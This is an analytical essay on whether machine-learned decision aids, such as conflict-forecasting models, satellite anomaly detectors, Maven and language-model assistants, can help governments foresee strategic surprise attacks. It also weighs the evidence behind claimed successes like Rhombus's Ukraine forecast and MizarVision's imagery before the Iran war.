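# Can machine-learned decision aids recognise strategic surprise, or do they amplify it?

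## Strategic surprise and the machine-learned aids used in warning

Strategic surprise is a move by an adversary, usually an attack, that a state's leaders did not expect and that changes the state's security position. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 is the textbook case, and Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 is a recent one. Strategic warning is a judgement that such a move is becoming likely, delivered to leaders in time for them to act. Tactical warning is narrower and concerns who will carry out a particular attack, and when, where and how. Governments have kept staffs for this work for decades. The United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning from 1978 to 2011, and NATO runs an Intelligence Warning System that tries to anticipate crises well in advance, according to Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a study of how warnings succeed and fail.

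Many of these staffs now also have machine-learned systems, which are programs that rely on patterns learned from data rather than rules written by a programmer. Some forecast where fighting will occur, some flag unusual activity in satellite images, and some help analysts read and draft reports. Such a system is a decision aid when people use its output to judge a threat but make the decision themselves. Whether these aids would help a state see an attack coming or make it more confident in a wrong judgement depends partly on how warnings fail when people work without them.

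### Signals, noise and prior conceptions

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of Pearl Harbor gave the field two terms from communications engineering, "signal" and "noise". A signal is evidence that points to a particular danger. Noise is everything that arrives with it, including irrelevant reports, rumours and evidence of dangers that never materialise. Wohlstetter found that American officials had many signals of Japan's intentions before December 1941 but could not pick them out, because each one also fitted several other explanations at the time. After an attack the right messages seem obvious, and anyone who studies a warning failure has to allow for that.

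Warning staffs choose indicators in advance. An indicator is an observable event, such as a troop movement, that they will treat as evidence for or against an attack. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Two Strategic Commands Help Field SINBAD to Assess Commercial Monitoring* (2026) points out that changes in logistics, infrastructure, supply movement and port activity often precede visible military activity, which makes them useful indicators. But armies also move for exercises and intimidation, so someone still has to decide what the movement means.

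People make that decision using a prior conception, the settled belief about an adversary that shapes how an organisation interprets new evidence. Before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence had ample reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but interpreted them through a conception that ruled out an attack. The conception also affects which evidence an organisation receives. Shmuel Bar, a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, calls this the "streetlight effect" (Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*). A service asks for information about the threats it knows of, receives it, and grows surer that it is looking in the right place. A model that learns only from what the service collected therefore starts with data skewed towards those known threats.

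Surprises differ in how much of the defender's understanding they prove wrong. In a situational surprise, as Bar uses the term, the defender knew of the threat but thought an attack improbable at that time or in those circumstances. In a fundamental surprise, the defender had never considered the event possible. Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war count as situational because the defenders already knew the attackers were adversaries. The atomic bombing of Japan was fundamental because Japanese leaders knew of the technology but thought a bomb infeasible. The fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 was also fundamental, and Western services missed it partly because they relied on the Shah's own security police for their view of the country.

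The difference matters for recovery. Israel had watched Hamas and Hezbollah so closely that it could take the offensive soon after October 2023, but it knew little about the Houthis in Yemen and took much longer to deal with them. Some attacks are hard to classify, however. Bar treats the attacks of 11 September 2001 as arguably a fundamental surprise, because American intelligence requirements did not include hijacked airliners as weapons, yet American services knew al-Qaida well and had warned about it. Whether an attack counts as unprecedented depends on how specifically it is described, because almost any attack is new in its details but familiar in outline. The same difficulty arises when someone asks whether a model's training data contained an event "like this one".

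### Where a warning can break

Warning requires five steps. Sensors and people collect information, someone detects a change, someone interprets it, the interpretation reaches leaders, and the leaders respond. *AI and expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes the early steps as delegation, in which leaders hand observation and then interpretation to an intelligence service because they cannot watch a foreign missile site themselves.

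Each step can fail in its own way. Collection fails when nobody is gathering the relevant material, or nobody can read it. By Bar's account, American signals intelligence had one Japanese linguist until 1937 and only a handful when war came. Detection fails when the material sits unread. The satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Interpretation fails when analysts fit what they have noticed to the wrong pattern. Britain's 2018 risk assessment rated the impact of pandemic influenza at five out of five and that of newly identified infectious diseases at three. COVID-19 then spread in ways the influenza plans had not allowed for.

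Later in the warning process, the problems lie with people and offices. In 2015 American intelligence knew that Russian hackers were inside the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the Democratic Party. As Ikani retells it, an FBI agent called the committee's switchboard, and the operator transferred the call to a general help desk. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails the next month. Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, by contrast, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their European Union counterparts in person. Their colleagues discounted them as "Russia hawks", and several governments had energy ties to protect.

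Time matters at all five steps. Even an accurate warning can arrive too late for a state to mobilise, as the last ones before Pearl Harbor may have done. Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026), a group of former Australian intelligence practitioners, put most of the blame for surprise on delay. In *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, they argue that states usually hold the information they need but fail to combine it as fast as events move, a condition they call "integration lag". Their cases, including 11 September and October 2023, fit the claim. But investigators searched these cases afterwards, knowing what to look for, so the cases cannot show how often the same scattered fragments turn up and nothing happens.

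"The warning failed" can therefore describe several different events, and Ikani proposes grading a warning on three dimensions instead of giving it a single verdict. The analytical dimension covers whether the service understood the threat accurately and in time, the process dimension whether the warning reached the right people, and the political dimension whether those people took it seriously and considered acting. Each dimension gets one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure or complete failure. For a warning to earn full marks, leaders must receive it in time, understand it, accept it, and see that the choice of what to do is theirs, but they need not stop the attack.

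| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| EU before the annexation of Crimea, 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

These grades are one scholar's reading of public records, and only the Crimean case is a military move. Another reader might give the EU a lower grade for analysis because the annexation surprised it. The typology is still useful for judging machines, because we can use it to ask which column an aid could change. A better detector might have improved the EU's analysis in 2014, but the ministers who distrusted Poland and Sweden would still have had their reasons for distrusting them.

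### Four kinds of decision aid

Conflict-risk models are the oldest and best documented of the aids. The leading public one is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run. It is trained on records of past violence and on socioeconomic, climatic, geographic and political data. Every month it forecasts the number of deaths in conflicts involving a state, 1 to 36 months ahead, and the probability that deaths will pass set levels. PRIO's *VIEWS* page describes forecasts for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares of 55 by 55 kilometres.

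For 2026, VIEWS forecast about 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, less than half the 59,600 recorded in 2025 by the time of the forecast. For Sudan it forecast 4,300, compared with about 7,200 recorded in 2025. PRIO (2025) explains that the forecasts allow for the possibility that wars end and tend to be conservative. It also reports that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024. This is a fair test of the forecasts' value for planning but a weak one of their value for warning, because wars that were deadly one year are often deadly the next.

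Two comparisons suggest that much of the forecasting skill comes from persistence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that uses only past patterns of conflict. Over 36 months it scored 0.93 on a measure called AUC, meaning that it ranked a place that saw conflict above one that did not 93 times in 100. Only the best combined VIEWS model scored higher, by a small margin, and the simpler model did better over the first three months. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) looks at the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023, where the VIEWS forecast closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only seven squares saw that many. This second comparison covers one border and one half-year, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the first.

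Other risk models gain precision by forecasting over a shorter period. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, interviewed officials, academics and suppliers in Britain and the United States. They found models that score a country's instability up to two years ahead, and others that predict where an event will happen but only days or weeks ahead. One complaint about the long-range scores was that policymakers already know, without a model, that Niger is less stable than Denmark.

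An anomaly detector uses sensor data to learn what is normal for a place and flag departures from it, without interpreting them. At an airfield, for example, it might learn the usual range for the number of aircraft on the apron in each season and raise an alert when the day's count falls far outside it. NATO is trying out such a service, SINBAD, which is built on daily images from the American satellite company Planet Labs. It monitors garrisons, ports, airfields and logistics sites on NATO's eastern flank and elsewhere, and NATO Allied Command Transformation says it has more than nine years of past data for comparison. Planet calls the service "proactive, broad-area anomaly detection", as quoted in Via Satellite's *Planet Wins New NATO Intelligence Deal* (2025).

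SINBAD has a modest aim. When a bidder asked how small an object NATO needed to distinguish, NATO Allied Command Transformation (2025) replied that it wanted only change detection and initial indications and warnings. SINBAD was still a pilot in May 2026. Its alerts show an analyst where to look, but the analyst has to work out why something changed.

Language-model assistants learn from very large collections of text and computer code, and they produce text such as summaries, translations, answers to questions and first drafts. This makes them the most flexible of the aids and the hardest to assign to one step of the chain. An assistant is doing detection when it sorts incoming reports, interpretation when it suggests what an adversary intends, and part of the work of telling leaders when it drafts the paper for the minister.

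Some language models also give forecasts. A user poses a question with a deadline and a clear way to settle it, such as whether one state's forces will cross another's border before 1 July. The model may search recent news, write out the reasons for and against, and return a probability. The underlying model can be the same one that powers an assistant, but anyone can check a probability after the deadline, whereas a paragraph saying that tensions "remain elevated" can be consistent with almost any outcome.

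### What governments use in 2026

The most widespread system is the American Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to apply AI to drone video. Its main contractor is the software company Palantir. Maven combines feeds from sensors and databases on one map, and the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which learn from labelled images, draw a yellow box around each vehicle or other object they recognise, and a person checks the label. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, projecting from 20,000 in May 2025 at the growth rate Palantir claims.

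Every US combatant command now uses Maven, which has replaced six to ten older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the Pentagon moved in March 2026 to make it a program of record, a status that brings stable funding. NATO's own version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared to run on the alliance's classified network, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

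Maven is mainly a tool for intelligence and targeting in a war already under way. Its best-known measure of success comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. This result is evidence of speed and savings in manpower, but it is little evidence of whether the system would help anyone judge that a neighbour's exercise is really an invasion. Language models have brought Maven closer to helping with that judgement. A former technical chief of the programme said that they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Anthropic's Claude, which has powered Maven's language-model functions and which the Pentagon reportedly used through Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, may have to be replaced. In a contract dispute the same year,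 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. Anthropic went to court over the label. Palantir's chief executive said in March 2026 that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic's and would probably work with other language models in future, but CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, would become available in Maven.

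The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is applying language models to analysis. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements, edit for clarity, check drafts against the agency's standards and flag trends. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes that report as written without humans and adds that the coworkers are due in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Ellis promised that the tools would not do analysts' thinking for them, although drafting key judgements is a good part of that thinking.

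The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in June that the agency would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct", while people would still choose which path to follow (Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). Correcting course is easy when mistakes show up quickly, but a warning system may run for years before a real attack tests it.

Much less is public about the forecasting aids. The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS for internal planning, but PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a funder, says that political sensitivities keep even the system's developers from learning exactly how the forecasts are used. Neither CSIS's account of Maven nor Defense One's report of Ellis's speech mentions language models that give probabilities. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommended in 2025 that agencies treat model outputs as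 data points for an analyst to compare rather than as finished intelligence.

### Hits, misses and the alert threshold

Any aid that raises alerts can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Attack in preparation | No attack in preparation |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

Most aids produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the score triggers an alert. Suppose a model has scored ten military build-ups, of which four led to attacks and six were exercises. The attacks scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3; the exercises scored 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.65, the model catches two attacks, misses two and raises one false alarm. Lowering it to 0.45 catches three attacks but raises two false alarms, and lowering it to 0.25 catches all four but raises three. The model itself is the same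 at each threshold. Reducing both missed attacks and false alarms would take a model that separated the two groups better, by scoring the attack now at 0.3 above the exercise now at 0.8.

Governments rather than engineers should set the alert threshold, because it depends on how they weigh the harm of a missed attack against that of a false alarm. Let p be the probability of an attack given the evidence, M the extra harm from missing a real attack, and F the harm from a false alarm. The expected harm is p × M without an alert and (1 − p) × F with one, so an alert is worthwhile when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is one per cent. The number of false alarms at that threshold depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks occur in the class of situations being judged.

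The formula treats F as fixed, but in practice F grows with use. Ikani attributes part of the EU's failure to heed warnings about Crimea to "cry-wolf syndrome", the loss of trust that follows repeated warnings of events that do not occur. A low threshold can therefore add hits in the table that are lost at the last step of the chain, because leaders have stopped listening.

The outcomes are also harder to score than the table suggests. If a warning leads a state to mobilise and the adversary then calls off its attack, the alert was a hit, but it looks like a false alarm to everyone outside the adversary's headquarters. Some aids also apply a threshold that nobody chose. A language-model assistant that condenses 400 reports into a page leaves out the reports that fall below its threshold, and a signal lost this way is not counted in any of the four boxes unless someone goes back to those reports.

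## The case that the aids can see what analysts miss

The case for decision aids starts with the fact that intelligence services collect more than their staff can read. Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company that sells warning software to governments, feeds its models more than 5,000 streams of open data in 250 languages. In 2019 it searched for Chinese fentanyl traffickers on behalf of American intelligence agencies. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that the company found twice as many companies and 400 per cent more people in suspicious trade than human analysts found alone. Finding a drug network and forecasting a war both depend on connecting records that no one person would read together, although a drug network is easier to verify than a forecast of war.

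Intelligence services also concentrate their people on a few countries. Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that software monitor the rest of the world and flag anomalies, so that managers can move analysts to a country before a crisis begins there. That would partly correct what Bar calls the "streetlight effect".

A model trained on enough data can also find indicators that no warning staff has listed, by picking out variables that changed before past crises. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who commanded American forces in Afghanistan and now advises Rhombus, described one such variable to The National (2023). Southern Afghanistan had no refrigeration, so traders trucked grapes and pomegranates to storage in Pakistan and back, paying bribes at Taliban checkpoints. Fruit prices therefore gave some indication of how many checkpoints there were. People found this link without a model,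 and the hope is that a model could search thousands of price series for others like it.

A model has no career or reputation that depends on an old assessment. Henry Wilkinson, chief intelligence officer of the risk consultancy Dragonfly, points out that many Middle East specialists failed to foresee the Arab uprisings that began in 2010, and thinks a conflict model would probably have given a slightly more objective reading of those countries. Balakrishnan and colleagues expect the same detachment to help analysts generate hypotheses. Where analysts would interpret an anomaly such as a closed port through their existing beliefs, a language model can offer ten explanations, including one that the head of the department has already ruled out. Its suggestions need not be accurate for this purpose, as long as they make the analyst think.

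All of this gives governments more time, and even a slightly earlier alert may let them act before an attack. But Balakrishnan and colleagues also warn that leaders may think a very early warning can wait.

### The SCSP and CETaS plan

The report by Balakrishnan and colleagues is the most detailed plan for putting these ideas into practice. It was published in April 2025 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American non-profit concerned with competition in AI, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The report identifies two uses as the most promising. An aid could track the indicators of conflict risk more accurately by drawing on more data and more kinds of data. It could also set out the possible consequences of a shock immediately after it happens, which would be especially useful for regions that intelligence services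 seldom study.

Neither use requires anyone to predict the date of an attack. The paper compares the task to tracking the tinder in a forest and predicting a fire's path without knowing when somebody will strike the match. It states that no AI system at the time could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, and some interviewees doubted that any would ever identify the moment a conflict breaks out.

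They blame two obstacles, the first of which is a lack of data. Weather forecasters have abundant records, and even a rare cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, but wars are few and their causes vary from place to place. The price of bread matters more to stability in Egypt, for example, and oil matters more in Nigeria. In some regions nobody collects the relevant data. The second obstacle is that wars and revolts can depend on the decisions of individuals, who may be impulsive or may be deceiving everyone around them. For example, a fruit seller who would not have been on any watch list triggered the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire.

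The first phase of the plan would collect records of tens of thousands of conflict and instability events and label their conditions and triggers consistently. Most existing collections hold dozens or hundreds of samples. In the second phase, agencies and companies would run many separate models on different data, and analysts would compare the results. Human judgement stays in the process partly because current systems tend to "fight the last war" in their training data. The third phase would merge the lessons from this work into one simulation, which would run thousands of times to show the different ways a conflict might start.

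| Phase | Main work | Staff | Start-up cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect and label data | 40–300 | Under $10m | $10m–60m |
| 2 | Run many models for analysts to compare | 1,200–1,300 | $220m–560m | $240m–460m |
| 3 | Build a single simulation | 400–600 | $520m–1,060m | $80m–120m |

These very rough figures come from estimates for new American military space organisations. The third phase also depends on a "standard model of conflict", a theory that would explain, with something like the confidence of physics, how wars begin. Political science has no such theory, so the plan's last step is a research goal, although it has a budget.

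### What has changed since the interviews

The interviews for the plan took place between September and December 2024, when language models that reason before they answer had only just appeared. Progress since then has been fast. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper from February, that AI had become able within the previous year to forecast world events about as accurately as experts. Image analysis has also advanced. Kong (2026) reports in *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting* on a Chinese system for analysing satellite images that, according to its developers, cuts analysis time and gets past obstacles without human intervention.

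Better models ease part of the data problem because they can turn old reports in many languages into consistent records at little cost, though they cannot increase the number of past wars to learn from. They might also help analysts understand the decisions of individuals. Pruet and colleagues discuss "social secrets", such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, and suggest that in the extreme case AI could approximate such a conversation from other evidence, without a spy or a leak. They present this as a possibility, and list how well AI performs under deception and tight time limits among the open questions.

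Those conditions are normal in strategic warning. Expert-level accuracy is also an average over many questions, and experts often fail to predict surprise attacks. The 2025 verdict on flashpoints therefore understates how well current models forecast in general, but general forecasting skill does not overturn it. To overturn it, the optimists need cases in which an aid warned of a real attack.

### Rhombus Power and the invasion of Ukraine

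Optimists most often cite the case of Rhombus. According to Bajak's May 2024 report for the Associated Press, the company, working for an American government client, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80 per cent certainty. That would date the forecast to about late October 2021.

Anshu Roy, the company's chief executive, had already described the work to The National in July 2023, 17 months after the invasion. He said the company's Guardian platform identified strategically important locations where activity had risen. It then searched its stored data on those places, including local business transactions near Russian bases, and the results suggested that people there were preparing for a long stay. The method is plausible, and the transactions are the kind of indicator that a warning staff might not have thought to list.

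The evidence that it worked in 2021 is much thinner. Neither article quotes a forecast dated before the invasion, names the client or gives the exact question. The wording matters because an 80 per cent chance of some Russian attack is a weaker forecast than an 80 per cent chance of a full-scale invasion by a set date. The articles also omit the score at which Guardian raises an alert and the number of other alerts it raised that year. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 without invading, and Guardian's assessment of that build-up would be as informative as its forecast in the autumn.

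Several publications have since repeated the claim, but its original source is still the company. Erskine and Miller (2026) write in *Computer says, "war"* that Rhombus has "reportedly" tested such a system, citing an article by the company's adviser, McChrystal, and its chief executive, Roy. Balakrishnan and colleagues, citing the Associated Press, call the predictions "reportedly accurate" but still treat them as evidence of the clear advantages AI could have. A policy brief quoted in Tech and Social Cohesion's *AI can predict war. But will we act in time?* cites the forecast without any such caution as proof of "staggering precision".

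SCSP also has a financial tie to Rhombus. On 2 April 2025, the same month the joint report came out, SCSP (2025) announced that the company would be the lead sponsor of its annual AI exhibition. SCSP is therefore not a disinterested source, though this is no evidence that the sponsorship shaped the report.

If the forecast was exactly as described, Guardian would have roughly matched the analysts using only open sources. American intelligence agencies had been picking up signs of a possible invasion for weeks by November 2021, when President Biden sent the director of the CIA to warn Vladimir Putin, according to Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026). Matching them would still be a considerable achievement, and it would matter most to governments that lack American satellites and intercepts.

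Balakrishnan and colleagues cite one other success, Raven Sentry, which the American military used to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. By October 2020 it was 70 per cent accurate, about as good as human analysts but much faster, according to The Decoder. Analysts used its output to decide where to point spy satellites and what communications to intercept. This is better evidence than a single forecast, because the Taliban attacked often enough for the system's accuracy to be measured. But Raven Sentry gave tactical warning in a war that had been going on for years, and a single accuracy figure does not separate misses from false alarms. The two successes may also not be independent, because Gradient Consulting's *The Economist: How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks*, a post by a consultancy that works for Rhombus, credits Rhombus with building Raven Sentry as well.

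### MizarVision and the build-up before the Iran war

A dated public record does exist for MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou that uses AI models to identify and count military equipment in satellite images. Its first large batch of images of the American build-up in the Middle East reportedly appeared on 20 February 2026 (NDTV, *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*). The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

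Ynet's *Find the F-22*, written while Washington and Tehran were still negotiating, lists what the company had published by then. The company had counted 22 American aircraft (16 KC-135 tankers and six E-3 radar planes) at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, identified air defence batteries in Qatar and Jordan, and followed the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford to Crete. Misbar (2026), which traced the expansion of Ovda air base in southern Israel, found that on 26 February the company released an image, taken there the day before, of what was probably a Patriot air defence system.

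Outsiders have confirmed some of this. *China's high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance* (Aris, 2026) reports that the trade publication Aviation Week verified the aircraft in one image of Prince Sultan. The American government took MizarVision seriously enough to sanction it, in a package that the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dates to 8 May. According to VOA, the stated reason was that the company had published images detailing American military activity during the war.

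So the aid detected real equipment before the event, and readers could see the results at the time. But plane-spotters outside RAF Lakenheath in England had also photographed American F-22 fighters on their way east on 17 February, and The Aviationist (2026) linked the deployment to a possible attack on Iran. When MizarVision showed 11 of the fighters at Ovda, it confirmed what the Israeli broadcaster KAN had reported the evening before, according to All Israel News' *Satellite images show 11 US F-22 Raptors at Israel's Ovda Air Force Base*.

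Ynet and the other outlets also report no forecast accompanying the published images. The images showed how many tankers stood on an apron, but Iran could not tell from that count alone whether Washington had decided to attack or wanted concessions in negotiations.

The claims grew after the war began. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* quotes a claim on MizarVision's website that the company tracked the American escalation before the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance". Yet analysts told the newspaper that the operation had caught Beijing off guard. Either the company tracked the escalation less well than it claims, or it tracked it well but the Chinese government did not receive a warning it believed. A second Hangzhou company, Jing'an Technology, says it located more than 100 American warships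 and recorded over 100,000 military movements in a few days.

MizarVision does not list its clients or data sources, and it has not published how many objects its models mislabelled. Chinese state media once said the company used images from Planet Labs, but Planet Labs told the newspaper that MizarVision was not a client and that the wartime images did not come from Planet Labs satellites.

### How much of the case survives selection

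Companies advertise their correct forecasts, and a few forecasts will be correct even if nobody has any skill. If 30 companies follow the same military build-up, and each has a one-in-ten chance of announcing an 80 per cent probability of invasion for no good reason, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If the invasion happens, that company can advertise its forecast while the rest keep quiet. A single correct forecast is also not enough to distinguish a skilled forecaster from one who says 80 per cent about every build-up, because both gave the same number for the one that became a war.

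Optimists can fairly reply that secrecy accounts for some of the missing evidence. Rhombus declines to name its government customers, and it could hardly publish what it told them during a crisis. But with its clients' consent, a company could lodge sealed, dated copies of all its forecasts with an outside body, which would open them years later and count both the failures and the hits. Until someone produces such a record, the Ukraine forecast should carry very little weight.

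The argument about detection is much stronger because it does not depend on one famous forecast. Anyone with a good image of Prince Sultan can check whether there were 16 tankers, and the same check works when no war follows. Speed is just as easy to measure. A state that uses these aids to find and count equipment, and to direct its satellites as the Raven Sentry analysts did, has good reason to expect a benefit.

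The promise that aids will help in neglected regions remains largely untested, because people were already paying attention in these cases. American forces were fighting in Afghanistan, American agencies were already studying Russia's preparations against Ukraine, and many aviation enthusiasts were looking for those F-22s. An aid has the most to add where few people are looking, but those places also have the least data. In April 2024 an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the American government, said that the government had modelled and labelled only about 3 per cent of the planet.

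Using a model to generate hypotheses is worth trying even if it has no record of successful predictions. As long as there are not too many bad suggestions, an analyst loses only a few minutes on each, while a good one might reopen a question that the office had closed. However, none of the reported successes tests this use. In each case, people were already considering the possibility of an attack, so we cannot tell whether a model would have raised it if they had not been.

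## The case that surprise will remain and the case that the aids make it worse

Many critics accept that decision aids can read and count faster than people, but doubt that this will end surprise. The fullest recent statement of that doubt is Joel Brenner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), published in *International Security*. Brenner headed American counterintelligence policy under the first three directors of national intelligence and now lectures at MIT. He concedes that AI will improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting, but argues that strategic surprises will continue. Other critics go further and argue that the aids will make surprise more likely.

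### Brenner's argument

Brenner also set out the argument for general readers in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), starting with data. An intelligence service can have a great deal of information and still lack the item it needs, because countries such as North Korea are hard to spy on, laws limit what agencies may use, and classification rules keep one office's secrets off another office's computers. Some of the information it receives is false, and Brenner expects AI to add to this by mass-producing disinformation and deepfakes. Developers can enlarge a small training set with synthetic data, but an algorithm generates that data to match the statistical properties of real records, so synthetic records of past wars still resemble past wars.

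Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data will tend to predict that an adversary will not do what it has never done. He attributes the American misjudgement over Cuba in 1962 to the same kind of reasoning.

Better analysis also does little for a leader whose mind is closed. Brenner cites the Israeli conception of 1973 and the senior American officers who refused in 1941 to war-game an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Brenner's most recent example is President Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz.

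There will also be no single machine to consult. Agencies, companies and adversaries already run competing systems, which Brenner expects to disagree. Brenner would worry more if the systems inside one government all agreed, because a government with only one view of an adversary is easier to surprise.

In the last step, Brenner treats the future as contingent. The same present can lead to several futures, so even perfect data would not settle which one will occur. Measurement error makes prediction harder. In weather forecasting, small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If an error doubled every two days, halving it at the start would add only two days of useful forecast. Politics is harder still to predict because, unlike the weather, people respond to predictions about them. If a state mobilises because it expects an attack, the government planning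 that attack may change its plans.

Brenner does not think artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with human-like abilities, would escape these limits. Such a machine would have a point of view and defend it persuasively, and anything with a point of view can be wrong about what will happen next.

### Betts and Handel's paradox

The older literature on intelligence failure supports much of this. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, judgement wavers and reforms decay. He blamed the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less on analysts who missed the relevant data.

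Betts also thought that the usual remedies create new problems. Appointing several advocates to argue different positions, for example, may strengthen mistaken arguments along with correct ones, and the leader who has to choose between the experts is seldom an expert. Raising the alarm more readily also causes problems. In May 1973, Israel's commanders thought an attack was more likely than they did in October. After the May alert proved wrong, the chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers.

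Aids could ease the shortage of time, one of the constraints Betts described. As a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never managed to read all the analysis relevant to his own work. A language model can summarise that material in minutes. But if Betts is right about leaders' psychology, a minister who has read an excellent summary may still reject it.

According to Gat's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024), every attempt at strategic surprise in the twentieth century succeeded. But such a count can easily leave out attacks that a good warning deterred, so it is better evidence that attackers who go ahead achieve surprise than that warning never works.

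Michael Handel, a strategy scholar at the US Naval War College, argued that the riskier an operation is, the less likely it seems to the victim, and the less risky it therefore becomes. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, traces this paradox to the different positions of weak and strong. A weak state or group cannot win an open fight, so it looks for a plan that would succeed if the enemy's forces were absent or asleep. The stronger side judges the same plan by what would happen if its forces were ready. It concludes that the plan is hopeless and dismisses reports of it, so its forces are not ready and the plan may work. Wirtz applies this to Hamas's attack in October 2023.

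An aid could counter part of the paradox by weighing the harm of an attack as well as its probability. Suppose a model gives an outlandish attack a probability of 0.5 per cent, and the harm of missing it (M) is 999 times the harm of a false alarm (F). The alert threshold, F / (F + M), is then 0.1 per cent, so an alert is worthwhile even though the attack probably will not happen. A person who thought the plan absurd might never do this calculation. However, if the probabilities were accurate, 199 out of 200 such alerts would be false, and Elazar lost his influence after one false alarm. The attacker may also notice the defender's preparations and choose a different plan. Brenner concludes that developers can train a model to consider the paradox but cannot make it disappear.

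### The missiles in Cuba, 1962

Surviving documents show how the analysts reasoned in Brenner's chief example. In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms shipments to Cuba. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies approved a joint estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), which explained the shipments as an effort to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion.

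Its drafters accepted that medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles on the island would give Moscow a considerable military advantage. But they judged such a deployment "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and with Soviet policy as they understood it, and thought a submarine base more likely.

Missile equipment had reached the San Cristóbal area, in western Cuba, one or two days earlier. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missiles on 14 October. Four days later, the government's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* estimated that western Cuba held at least eight launchers and sixteen missiles with a range of 1,020 nautical miles.

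Brenner writes that the United States flew no U-2s over Cuba for 38 days, but according to Holland (2005), in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, flights continued and none covered the area where the missiles were. On 29 August a U-2 had found launch sites for the SA-2, the anti-aircraft missile that had brought down an American U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, feared losing another. On 10 September they got agreement to replace one long overflight with four cautious missions, two over international waters and two across small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The CIA also routinely cancelled flights when forecasters expected more than 25 per cent cloud, and it was hurricane season.

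Although the restrictions explain why discovery took a month, they cannot explain the estimate, because there was almost nothing to photograph at San Cristóbal until just before the agencies approved it.

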